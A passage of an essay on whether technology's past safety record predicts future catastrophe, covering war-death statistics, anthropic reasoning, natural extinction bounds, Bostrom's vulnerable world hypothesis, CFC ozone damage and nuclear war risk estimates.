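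Recorded wars that killed at least 145,000 people in today's terms killed an average of 17.7 million. The shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. For other cutoffs between 50,000 and 1 million deaths, it was 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average. Most of the difference comes from wars larger than any that have happened. No conflict in the data killed more than 19 percent of the world's population, but under the fitted curve, about 1 in 200 wars above the 145,000 cutoff would. A record of a few hundred wars could easily include none that large.

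Historians disagree about many of the death tolls, so Cirillo and Taleb recalculated the tail's exponent with different estimates. They also removed up to 10 percent of the larger wars at random, 100,000 times. In more than 99 percent of these trials, the tail was still heavy enough to make the mean look infinite.

Cirillo and Taleb then turned to the "long peace", the absence of war between the great powers since 1945. Steven Pinker had cited it in an earlier book as part of a long decline in violence. In the raw data, wars that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars come at random at that rate, there is a 52 percent chance of going 60 years without one, so the long peace would not be surprising. Since 1500, the gaps between large wars have looked like the gaps between random accidents, with no trend in either direction. Cirillo and Taleb concluded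 that the data neither support nor rule out a real change since 1945.

Spagat accepts that very large wars remain possible, but he objects that Cirillo and Taleb treat all the wars of 2,000 years as the product of one unchanging process, though that period runs from Roman infantry to nuclear weapons. He also objects that the only evidence they would accept against this assumption, the dates and sizes of very large wars, accumulates too slowly to be useful. If the average gap between such wars had risen in 1945 from 100 years to 500, we would need centuries to notice. Spagat would also consider the spread of democracy, trade and international organizations, and on that basis he called another world war within Europe extremely far-fetched. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since brought a large war back to the continent, though one far smaller than either world war.

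Later statistical work has not settled the dispute. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset compared the historical record with many simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes. He counted five wars between states from 1940 to 2003 that each caused more than about 26,600 battle deaths, or one every 12.8 years. In a 2018 paper, he had estimated that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance. Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, calls the fall in violence after 1945 an optical illusion. If the count starts just after the worst war on record, the years that follow will look calm.

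Fagan's group avoided this problem by having a computer search for dates when the distribution of war deaths changed, without choosing any date in advance. They first tested the available methods on artificial data with one change built in, and most failed to find exactly one. In the real data, the method they chose found changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. This is some evidence for the long peace and against a single unchanging process. But the change around 1910 came just before the world wars, the two deadliest wars of the 20th century, so a new period can also be much worse than the one before it.

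The data are poor as well. A common estimate of deaths in the Taiping rebellion in 19th-century China is 20 million, and some estimates reach 70 million. One of the two data sets that Fagan's group used lists only about 111,000, because it covers only battle deaths in the later part of the war. Researchers also have no good theory of why wars have this distribution. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) notes that a war can become large only by starting large, lasting long or growing more intense, and that size and duration are only weakly correlated. Without such a theory, we can't be confident that the curve continues beyond the largest war so far, and most of the extra deaths in the shadow mean come from that range.

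I think the finding about averages is stronger than the finding about trends. In a heavy-tailed record the average is likely to be too low, even if the risk of war fell in 1945. The assumption that 2,000 years of wars come from one pool is much more doubtful, and Spagat is right to question it. But anyone who agrees with him should ask the same question about 2,000 years of inventions. Cirillo and Taleb themselves mention one reason for doubt. A war in ancient Italy could not affect people in Australia, whereas people now have the technology to kill nearly everyone.

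### Whether survivors can trust a clean record

The record may have another problem. Every civilization that looks back at its own history will find that no invention has destroyed it, however dangerous invention is, because an invention that killed everybody would leave nobody to look back. It is therefore unclear whether we can learn anything about the danger from such a record.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that a long run of good outcomes can seriously mislead us about natural disasters. Imagine 2,000 planets with intelligent life, each with a 50 percent chance of a giant volcanic eruption in some period. Life has only a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. About 1,000 planets have an eruption, and 100 of those survive, as do the 1,000 planets that had none. Of the 1,100 planets with survivors to study the rocks, only 100, or 1 in 11, have an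 eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high.

The deadlier the event, the larger this factor becomes. An event that no one could survive would never appear in anyone's records, however likely it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events. The problem is smaller if we have evidence from elsewhere. For example, astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids with telescopes, so they don't have to rely on craters on Earth.

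Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that we don't need to correct for the fact that we could only have observed a history in which we survived. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where Earth's volcanoes can't harm her. Jill sees that life on Earth has survived for a long time and infers that deadly eruptions are rare. Nobody would object to this, since she would have been there to see it if life on Earth had ended. But Jack knows everything about Earth that she knows. They differ only in who they are, which has no bearing on how common deadly eruptions are, so he should reach the same conclusion.

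Thomas thinks the argument for a correction overlooks that survival is itself evidence. This evidence can be strong. Suppose there are a million safe worlds, where each invention has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, and a million dangerous worlds, where the chance is 1 in 100. After 1,000 inventions, about 905,000 of the safe worlds and 43 of the dangerous ones are left. The survivors in both kinds of world see a perfect record, but almost all of them live in safe worlds, so they are right to infer that their own world is probably safe.

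The factor of 5.5 is correct if we already know the chance of an eruption. If that chance were 50 percent, we should expect survivors to find eruptions in only 1 period out of 11. But we are trying to estimate the chance from the record. Among planets that have survived for a long time with eruptions in 1 period out of 11, most have that record because eruptions really are about that rare, and few because they were extraordinarily lucky. Thomas shows that the two effects exactly cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair estimate.

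*Against Anthropic Shadow* had earlier made a similar argument about a planet where the color of the sky depends on past catastrophes. People who see a blue sky would find fewer catastrophes in their history than the true rate would suggest. But the color of the sky gives them no information about the risk beyond what is already in their history, and on this argument, neither does being alive.

Thomas's conclusion depends on a disputed point about how to reason from one's own existence. When the number of people who ever live depends on a chance event, some philosophers think that learning who you are should change your estimate of that chance. Thomas prefers the ordinary rule that our confidence in an event should match its known chance, and admits that this will be controversial. I think Thomas has the better argument, because it would be strange to ignore evidence that any outsider would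 accept. But someone who insists on taking it for granted that observers exist, whatever the danger, can still say that survival proves nothing.

If he is right, people who apply Laplace's rule to inventions don't need to correct it for survivorship, even for inventions that would kill everyone. If he is wrong, we can learn nothing about those inventions from the record and have only our priors. The dispute matters much less for a disaster that kills, say, 20 percent of humanity, because the survivors would know about it.

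### The natural risk of extinction

Humanity's survival gives us a much longer record than its inventions do. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to put an upper bound on the annual chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones. The paper assumes a constant hazard rate *μ* per year, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, our chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower.

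A less strict test gives a smaller upper limit. At an annual extinction risk of 1 in 87,000, our species would have had a 10 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is probably lower than that. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, the same test gives a limit of 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the limit from the stricter test comes to about 0.7 percent, and these two come to about 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent.

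Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also worried about survivorship bias, because a species may have to survive a long time before it develops science and can date its own fossils. They modeled several ways in which this could happen. If science depends on a single lucky step, the limits change by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science before dying out would have done so unusually fast, so they would find that they were young, whereas we find that we are old. The limits fail only if it is almost impossible to develop science early. They consider this implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread. Thomas thinks the limits hold even in that case, because our species still survived the long wait for science.

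Other evidence is consistent with the limits on extinction risk. A typical mammal species has an annual extinction risk of at most about 1 in 550,000, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

This is probably the most reassuring result from a record of survival, but it applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it doesn't cover nuclear weapons, biological weapons or man-made climate change. It can still be useful for natural dangers that technology makes worse. For instance, if a natural disease now has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the lowest limit is right.

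A new technology's record starts when people first use it. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the 10 percent test that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural causes shows only that their annual risk of causing extinction is probably below about 1 in 35. For a technology that is one year old, the same test rules out only an annual risk above 90 percent. Almost everyone thinks the real risks are far smaller, and they may well be right, but they have to base that belief on how the technology works and who controls it.

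## Thought experiments about inventions that would destroy their inventors

In 1955, Fortune magazine asked a group of prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980. According to The Free Press, most of them foresaw a fabulous future. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology?*, instead described a crisis that he expected to get much worse. He had helped develop the atomic bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission.

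He thought industrial societies had been fairly safe until the early 20th century because they had room to expand. New inventions caused conflict, but countries could absorb it by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. People mostly used faster machines to do larger things in the same time, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. Each improvement therefore enlarged the area that one decision could affect, and by 1955 that area was close to the whole earth. He expected that nations would soon be as fragile in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

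If von Neumann was right, most of technology's good record comes from a time when the world could absorb more harm than it can now. His concerns went beyond weapons. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and he expected governments to control the climate within a few decades and use it as a weapon. That forecast was wrong, and so was his suggestion that energy might be free by now, but his argument about the size of the earth does not depend on either prediction.

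Von Neumann thought it was hopeless to try to ban the dangerous inventions and keep the rest, because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Governments had tried to separate secret military science from open science, but each success lasted perhaps five years. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts. He recommended patience, flexibility and a long series of small, correct decisions. His most hopeful remark was that humanity had come through similar tests before, although he had already argued that those tests were easier.

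He was too pessimistic about separating technology's useful applications from its harmful ones in at least one case. About 30 countries now run nuclear power plants, but only nine have nuclear weapons. The physics is in textbooks, but the material for a bomb is very hard to make. Nobody designed that difficulty, and Bostrom based a thought experiment on this fact.

### The urn and the vulnerable world hypothesis

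Bostrom imagines an urn containing a ball for every possible idea, discovery and invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. They have not yet drawn a black one, which he credits to luck rather than care or wisdom.

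The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they have first moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which describes the world today, has three parts:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
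- Nations have no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, especially when their own security is at stake.
- People have many different motives. Most actors care a good deal about their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 percent of humanity or a long collapse in world output, which is lower than the threshold for a black swan technology. Killing 15 percent of humanity would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, but the other 7 billion people might keep their vaccines, clean water and electricity. So Bostrom's hypothesis could be true even if no single invention ever outweighs all the good that technology has done. He chose this threshold to identify when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic prevention. He also mentions a stricter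 version of the hypothesis, about extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

On September 12, 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of metal, some glass and a battery.

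Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, and if he said nothing, one of them would soon have had the same idea. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the government would have closed university departments, and the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was until some of them worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it too.

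After bombs destroyed the first few cities, governments might have tried to confiscate the ingredients. But a civilization can hardly do without metal, and bits of glass would have remained for decades. In the milder of Bostrom's two endings, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and face execution for owning forbidden materials. In the worse one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody has the means to make another bomb. The danger would return once the survivors learned to make glass and batteries again.

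Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. One in a million of today's population is about 8,000 people. If only one in 20 of them succeeded, they would destroy 400 cities. Matt Clancy points out that harmful projects have trouble recruiting, but that would offer no protection against people who could each act alone.

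A weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous if it does more damage. Bostrom compares a small nuclear bomb with a pathogen that kills billions after one release, and supposes that either takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If 20 such teams tried every year, each with a 10 percent chance of success, they would destroy about two cities a year with bombs, but with the pathogen there would be an 88 percent chance of a worldwide catastrophe in the first year.

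People could not have known from everyday experience which kind of world they lived in. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the top US military officer in World War II, said as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry. It does seem absurd that pushing together two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city.

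Energy accounts for little of the expense of building a nuclear bomb. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but Nielsen calculates that the energy in a kiloton of explosive would cost only around $50,000 as electricity. The main obstacle is the fissile material. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought the rest of the work on a crude weapon was alarmingly simple.

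Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". The laws of physics had always made it hard, so "lucky" has to describe what people knew. Physicists investigated the atom before they could tell how hard it would be to make a weapon from the results, and they would have done the same if it had been easy.

### Other ways to devastate civilization

Easy nukes are one of four types of vulnerability that Bostrom describes.

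| Type | Who causes the devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups with very unusual motives | Easy nukes |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors, usually states, that have strong incentives to use a destructive technology | Safe first strike |
| Type-2b | A great many people who each do slight damage for ordinary reasons | Worse global warming |
| Type-0 | People who use a technology in good faith and do not know about a hidden risk | Surprising strangelets |

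"Safe first strike" is a version of the Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. In reality, by the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. Suppose that, in the imagined version, a country would lose 100 units if its rival attacked first, but only 5 if it attacked first itself. Its expected loss would then be lower if it attacked whenever it thought the chance of a strike by its rival was above 5 percent. The rival would know this and have the same reason to hurry. If enough submarines could survive to retaliate, a country would lose about 100 units even if it attacked first, so it would no longer have this incentive.

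In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No single driver or farmer does much harm. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that tempting half of them required a saving of 2 percent, this would help only in cases where the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

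The "surprising strangelets" of the last type come from a physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into another form, called strange matter, until it has consumed the planet. Physicists who studied this possibility found the chance negligible, and Bostrom worries more about an error in such an analysis. He includes in this type only disasters that would have happened even if everyone had been cooperating. Suppose the builders of the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1 percent chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, in which case much of the blame for a disaster would belong to the rivalry.

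These differences affect which remedies could help. More careful testing might reveal a hidden risk, but it wouldn't stop a person who wants to destroy a city. Even halving the number of such people would reduce the danger from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, in Bostrom's estimate. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one attacker kill a million people or everyone alive, a range of about 3.9 orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed to cause it lies between the new total and the old one. That interval spans a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is about 8 percent of the range.

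### What an imagined disaster is evidence for

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. We can't use easy nukes to estimate how likely a black ball is, because he chose the story's ending, as Taleb did with the turkey. The story does show that such an invention is conceivable, and that people could have discovered one without doing anything differently.

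The easy nukes thought experiment is relevant to what people believe before they look at the record. Someone who started with a 50 percent chance that disastrous inventions are impossible would, after 1,000 harmless ones, put the chance that the next one is disastrous at about 1 in a million. If reading about easy nukes convinced them that they should have started at only 10 percent, the same calculation would give about 1 in 110,000. At 1 percent, it would give about 1 in 11,000. The thought experiment is a reason to lower the starting percentage, but it doesn't show by how much.

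Some imagined disasters also conflict with what we know about the world. Bostrom concedes in a note that civilization could probably never have arisen if the climate were as sensitive as in "worse global warming". The air once held about ten times as much carbon dioxide as it does now, and with a climate that sensitive, the heat would have disrupted the evolution of complex life. The same argument might apply to easy nukes. If a few common materials could set off a nuclear explosion, it would probably have happened by accident long ago.

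Nielsen thinks this is only partly reassuring. Matter can form so many arrangements that almost none of them have arisen by chance, even over billions of years, but people who understand a process can go straight to the arrangement they want. For example, as far as anyone knows, there had been no nuclear explosion on Earth in 4.5 billion years before physicists set off the first atomic bomb, less than 12 years after Szilard's walk.

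He also describes a planet whose inhabitants have never seen a fire and don't suspect that their world could burn. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Eventually their chemists learn to make oxygen and a strong spark. Magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first fire could spread across all the sand on the planet. Until then, all their inventions would have been safe, and their ignorance of chemistry would have been their main protection.

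Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, and the planet may not be possible. Lava or a large meteorite might have burned the sand long before anyone evolved. But unlike easy nukes, the example doesn't obviously break any law of physics. It also shows that a world's safety can depend on accidents such as what its sand is made of, so we can't settle the question for Earth from physics alone.

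He contrasts the vulnerable world with a "friendly world hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global cooperation stay as weak as they are now. The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, and a range of positions lies between them. For instance, a world in which technology was almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity but could not end civilization would be both vulnerable and friendly.

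Nielsen writes that he assumed a friendly world for most of his life but now doubts it. He says many technology enthusiasts treat it as too obvious to need an argument. Neither hypothesis is easy to test, because both are about every technology that people could ever invent. A cheap invention that wiped out humanity would refute the friendly-world hypothesis, but it would not prove that disaster had been nearly inevitable.

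### Whether progress brings its own protection

Later inventions often make earlier ones safe, which couldn't happen if the balls in the urn were independent. Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) uses this to defend rapid progress. Better vaccines, masks or engineered immune systems could make a deadly virus harmless. Even the technology behind easy nukes might power vehicles that let people live too far apart to be good targets.

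He argues that people should draw many balls at once, because the danger and its antidote may then come out together. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote to it. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. This falls to about 45 percent if they draw ten at a time, and about 25 percent if they draw 50. Wider progress helps in this model, but it has to be much wider to help a lot.

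Faster progress can also help if a dangerous invention does not cause disaster at once. Suppose the antidote arrives ten years after the danger, and each year in between carries a 5 percent chance of disaster. The total risk is 40 percent. If progress goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the risk falls to 23 percent.

But once an antidote is invented, it still has to be made and distributed. A vaccine has to reach billions of people to counter a virus that an attacker has to release only once. Von Neumann's remark about human habits applies here, since faster research does not make governments agree or people accept a vaccine any sooner. If six of the ten years go to making and distributing the antidote, doubling the speed of research shortens the gap only to eight years, which leaves a risk of 34 percent.

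The argument also assumes that every black ball has an antidote. Tabarrok thinks this is almost certain because white balls are so much more common. He puts the ratio of black to white at no more than about 1 in 500 million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take a record of 1.5 billion harmless inventions. Even if the figure is right, the white balls might not include a defense against a particular weapon. Bostrom suspects that there may be no protective technology against nuclear explosions. He and Tabarrok agree that the order in which inventions arrive matters. This is the idea behind differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

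### The dangers of surveillance

If an antidote might come too late, governments could try to catch everyone who prepares an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be building a weapon. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would need global governance, since one country that refused to take part could shelter an attacker. The system would take years to build, so governments that waited for a black ball to appear might act too late.

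Tabarrok replies that such a system could itself cause the devastation that Bostrom wants to prevent. By his account, states caused the events that have come closest to the 15 percent threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's population. A world government would have to crush resistance to stay in power. It would have reason to stop inventions that might weaken it, including antidotes, and to develop the most destructive weapons for itself. It also might not use its power well. Many governments could stop subsidizing fossil fuels but don't because the subsidies benefit powerful groups.

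The history he cites proves that states can kill on this scale, but we can't infer from it how often a world government would. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the world is vulnerable, and surveillance would prevent the disaster half the time. Surveillance would then cut the chance of devastation by 10 percentage points. If the government running it raised the chance of devastation by more than 10 points, the world would be in more danger, even leaving aside the loss of privacy and freedom. Neither Bostrom nor Tabarrok estimates these probabilities.

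Bostrom claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason for surveillance, which is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is, but he does not argue that surveillance is the right choice all things considered. He leaves most of the reasons against it outside his paper, though he mentions several, including the risks that despots could no longer be overthrown and that a world government might never allow a better system to replace it. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in some laboratories, closer tracking of dangerous materials and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He warns that these would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

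## Harms that surfaced late: CFCs and nuclear weapons

Bostrom's disasters are hypothetical, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and nuclear weapons are real technologies that could have done far more harm than they have so far. Their histories show how people discovered the dangers, how long that took and how they responded.

### A safe refrigerant

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, and leaks killed people. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley, who had earlier developed leaded gasoline, found that CFCs could replace them. CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous, which Midgley demonstrated by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. By the tests known at the time, they were among the safest industrial chemicals.

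CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe but also lets them damage the ozone layer. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, CFCs circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. When they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom. By repeating this process, one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage the DNA of plants and animals.

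Nobody was looking for this danger. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic with a detector he had invented, and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. The chemist Sherwood Rowland heard about the measurements and wondered what eventually happened to the CFCs. He and Mario Molina published the answer in 1974, more than 40 years after Midgley invented them.

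Theorists had expected a slow loss of ozone around the world. In 1985, British scientists in Antarctica instead reported that the ozone layer above them was thinning sharply every spring. Before 1979, nobody had observed less than 220 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead. The lowest value fell from 194 in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. Theorists had failed to predict this "ozone hole" because they had left out chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds. NASA's satellites had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

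Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. The treaty at first required countries to cut the main CFCs by only about half, but later amendments banned nearly all production. Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that runs the treaty.

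### The world that the treaty avoided

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which ozone-depleting substances were not regulated and grew by 3 percent a year. Their computer model linked the chemistry of the atmosphere to its winds and temperatures. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67 percent by 2065. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell almost to zero within about five years, when the air there became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where much of humanity lives.

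Ultraviolet light also stunts plants, which take up much of the carbon dioxide people emit. Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added this effect by linking models of ozone, plant damage, the carbon cycle and the climate, again with 3 percent growth. Young told the earth science magazine Eos that by about 2100, plants in the simulation took up only 15 percent as much carbon as they would with the treaty. The carbon dioxide left in the air would have warmed the planet by a further 0.5 to 1.0 degrees Celsius. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5 degrees.

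These simulations describe something close to a worst case, because they assume that people would have kept making more CFCs every year while the atmosphere lost two-thirds of its ozone. In Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, Young himself hoped that the world would never have gone that far. People would probably have reacted to rising skin cancer and failing crops well before 2065, but they could not have repaired the damage quickly, because the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years.

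Even in the worst case, CFCs might not have counted as a black swan technology. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. A worldwide toll several times larger would still be small compared with the number of lives medicine has saved. Damage to crops and ecosystems could have been far worse, but neither simulation estimated how many people it would have killed.

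The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, concluded in his Nobel lecture that "mankind has been extremely lucky" because industry used CFCs rather than bromine compounds. Bromine is chemically similar to chlorine, but Crutzen put it at about 100 times as destructive to ozone, atom for atom, and it does not need polar clouds to do its damage. If industry had used bromine compounds, he thought there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists could have identified the cause.

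Luck may not be the whole explanation, because bromine is rarer and more expensive than chlorine, which gave manufacturers a reason to prefer chlorine. But they did use bromine compounds in fire extinguishers, and nobody chose chlorine for refrigerators to protect the stratosphere. If chlorine had been the scarcer element, the same inventors, with the same good intentions and safety tests, could have chosen bromine and caused a far larger disaster.

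### A slow recovery

The ozone layer is healing slowly. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. In 2022 they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. They have since released the executive summary of their next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of the year. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the Antarctic hole to recover in the 2070s.

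The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes its size in 2026 to unusual winds around Antarctica. The 2026 hole would have been even larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

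Some of the delay comes from the treaty's exemption for CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Governments allowed this use because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are delaying the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed adding monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them.

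### Two nights when nuclear war may have been close

People knew from the start that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but one of the largest dangers surfaced late. Before the first test in 1945, physicists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Almost nobody studied what the smoke from burning cities would do to the climate until 1982, when the world already had more than 50,000 warheads. That year, Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the smoke could darken the sky for weeks.

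Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though people may have come close more than once. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow, its air was foul, and temperatures inside had passed 45 degrees Celsius. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet veterans have disputed parts of Orlov's account, so it is unclear how close Savitsky came to firing.

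On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, though he later said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for ground radar to confirm an attack, so nobody knows whether a different report from him would have led to war.

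### How likely is nuclear war?

In 2008, Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, estimated the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war by breaking the path to it into steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a major crisis between the superpowers, or 6 percent a year. He assumed that one in three would become such a crisis, that 10 to 50 percent of crises would lead someone to use a nuclear weapon, and that 10 to 50 percent of those uses would grow into full-scale war. Multiplying the steps gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. The whole range comes from the last two steps, which are guesses because no crisis has ever led to the use of a nuclear weapon.

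Other methods give an even wider range. In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modeled only false alarms between the United States and Russia. Their 90 percent range for the yearly chance of war ran from roughly 0.02 to 7 percent. For a 2024 report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question of nuclear risk experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. It asked how likely a nuclear conflict that kills more than 10 million people is by 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent, or about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year if spread evenly over the period.

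The record cannot settle the disagreement. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 0.1 percent, the chance of avoiding one for those 77 years would have been 93 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would still have been 46 percent. Only much higher yearly figures are hard to reconcile with the record. At 5 percent, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war would have been about 2 percent.

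All these estimates also predate some recent changes. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads worldwide in January 2025, down from around 70,000 in 1986, but China's arsenal had grown to at least 600. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine as high as 50 percent if its army there faced collapse. Russia did not use one, but a single case can't show whether that estimate was too high.

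### How many people would die?

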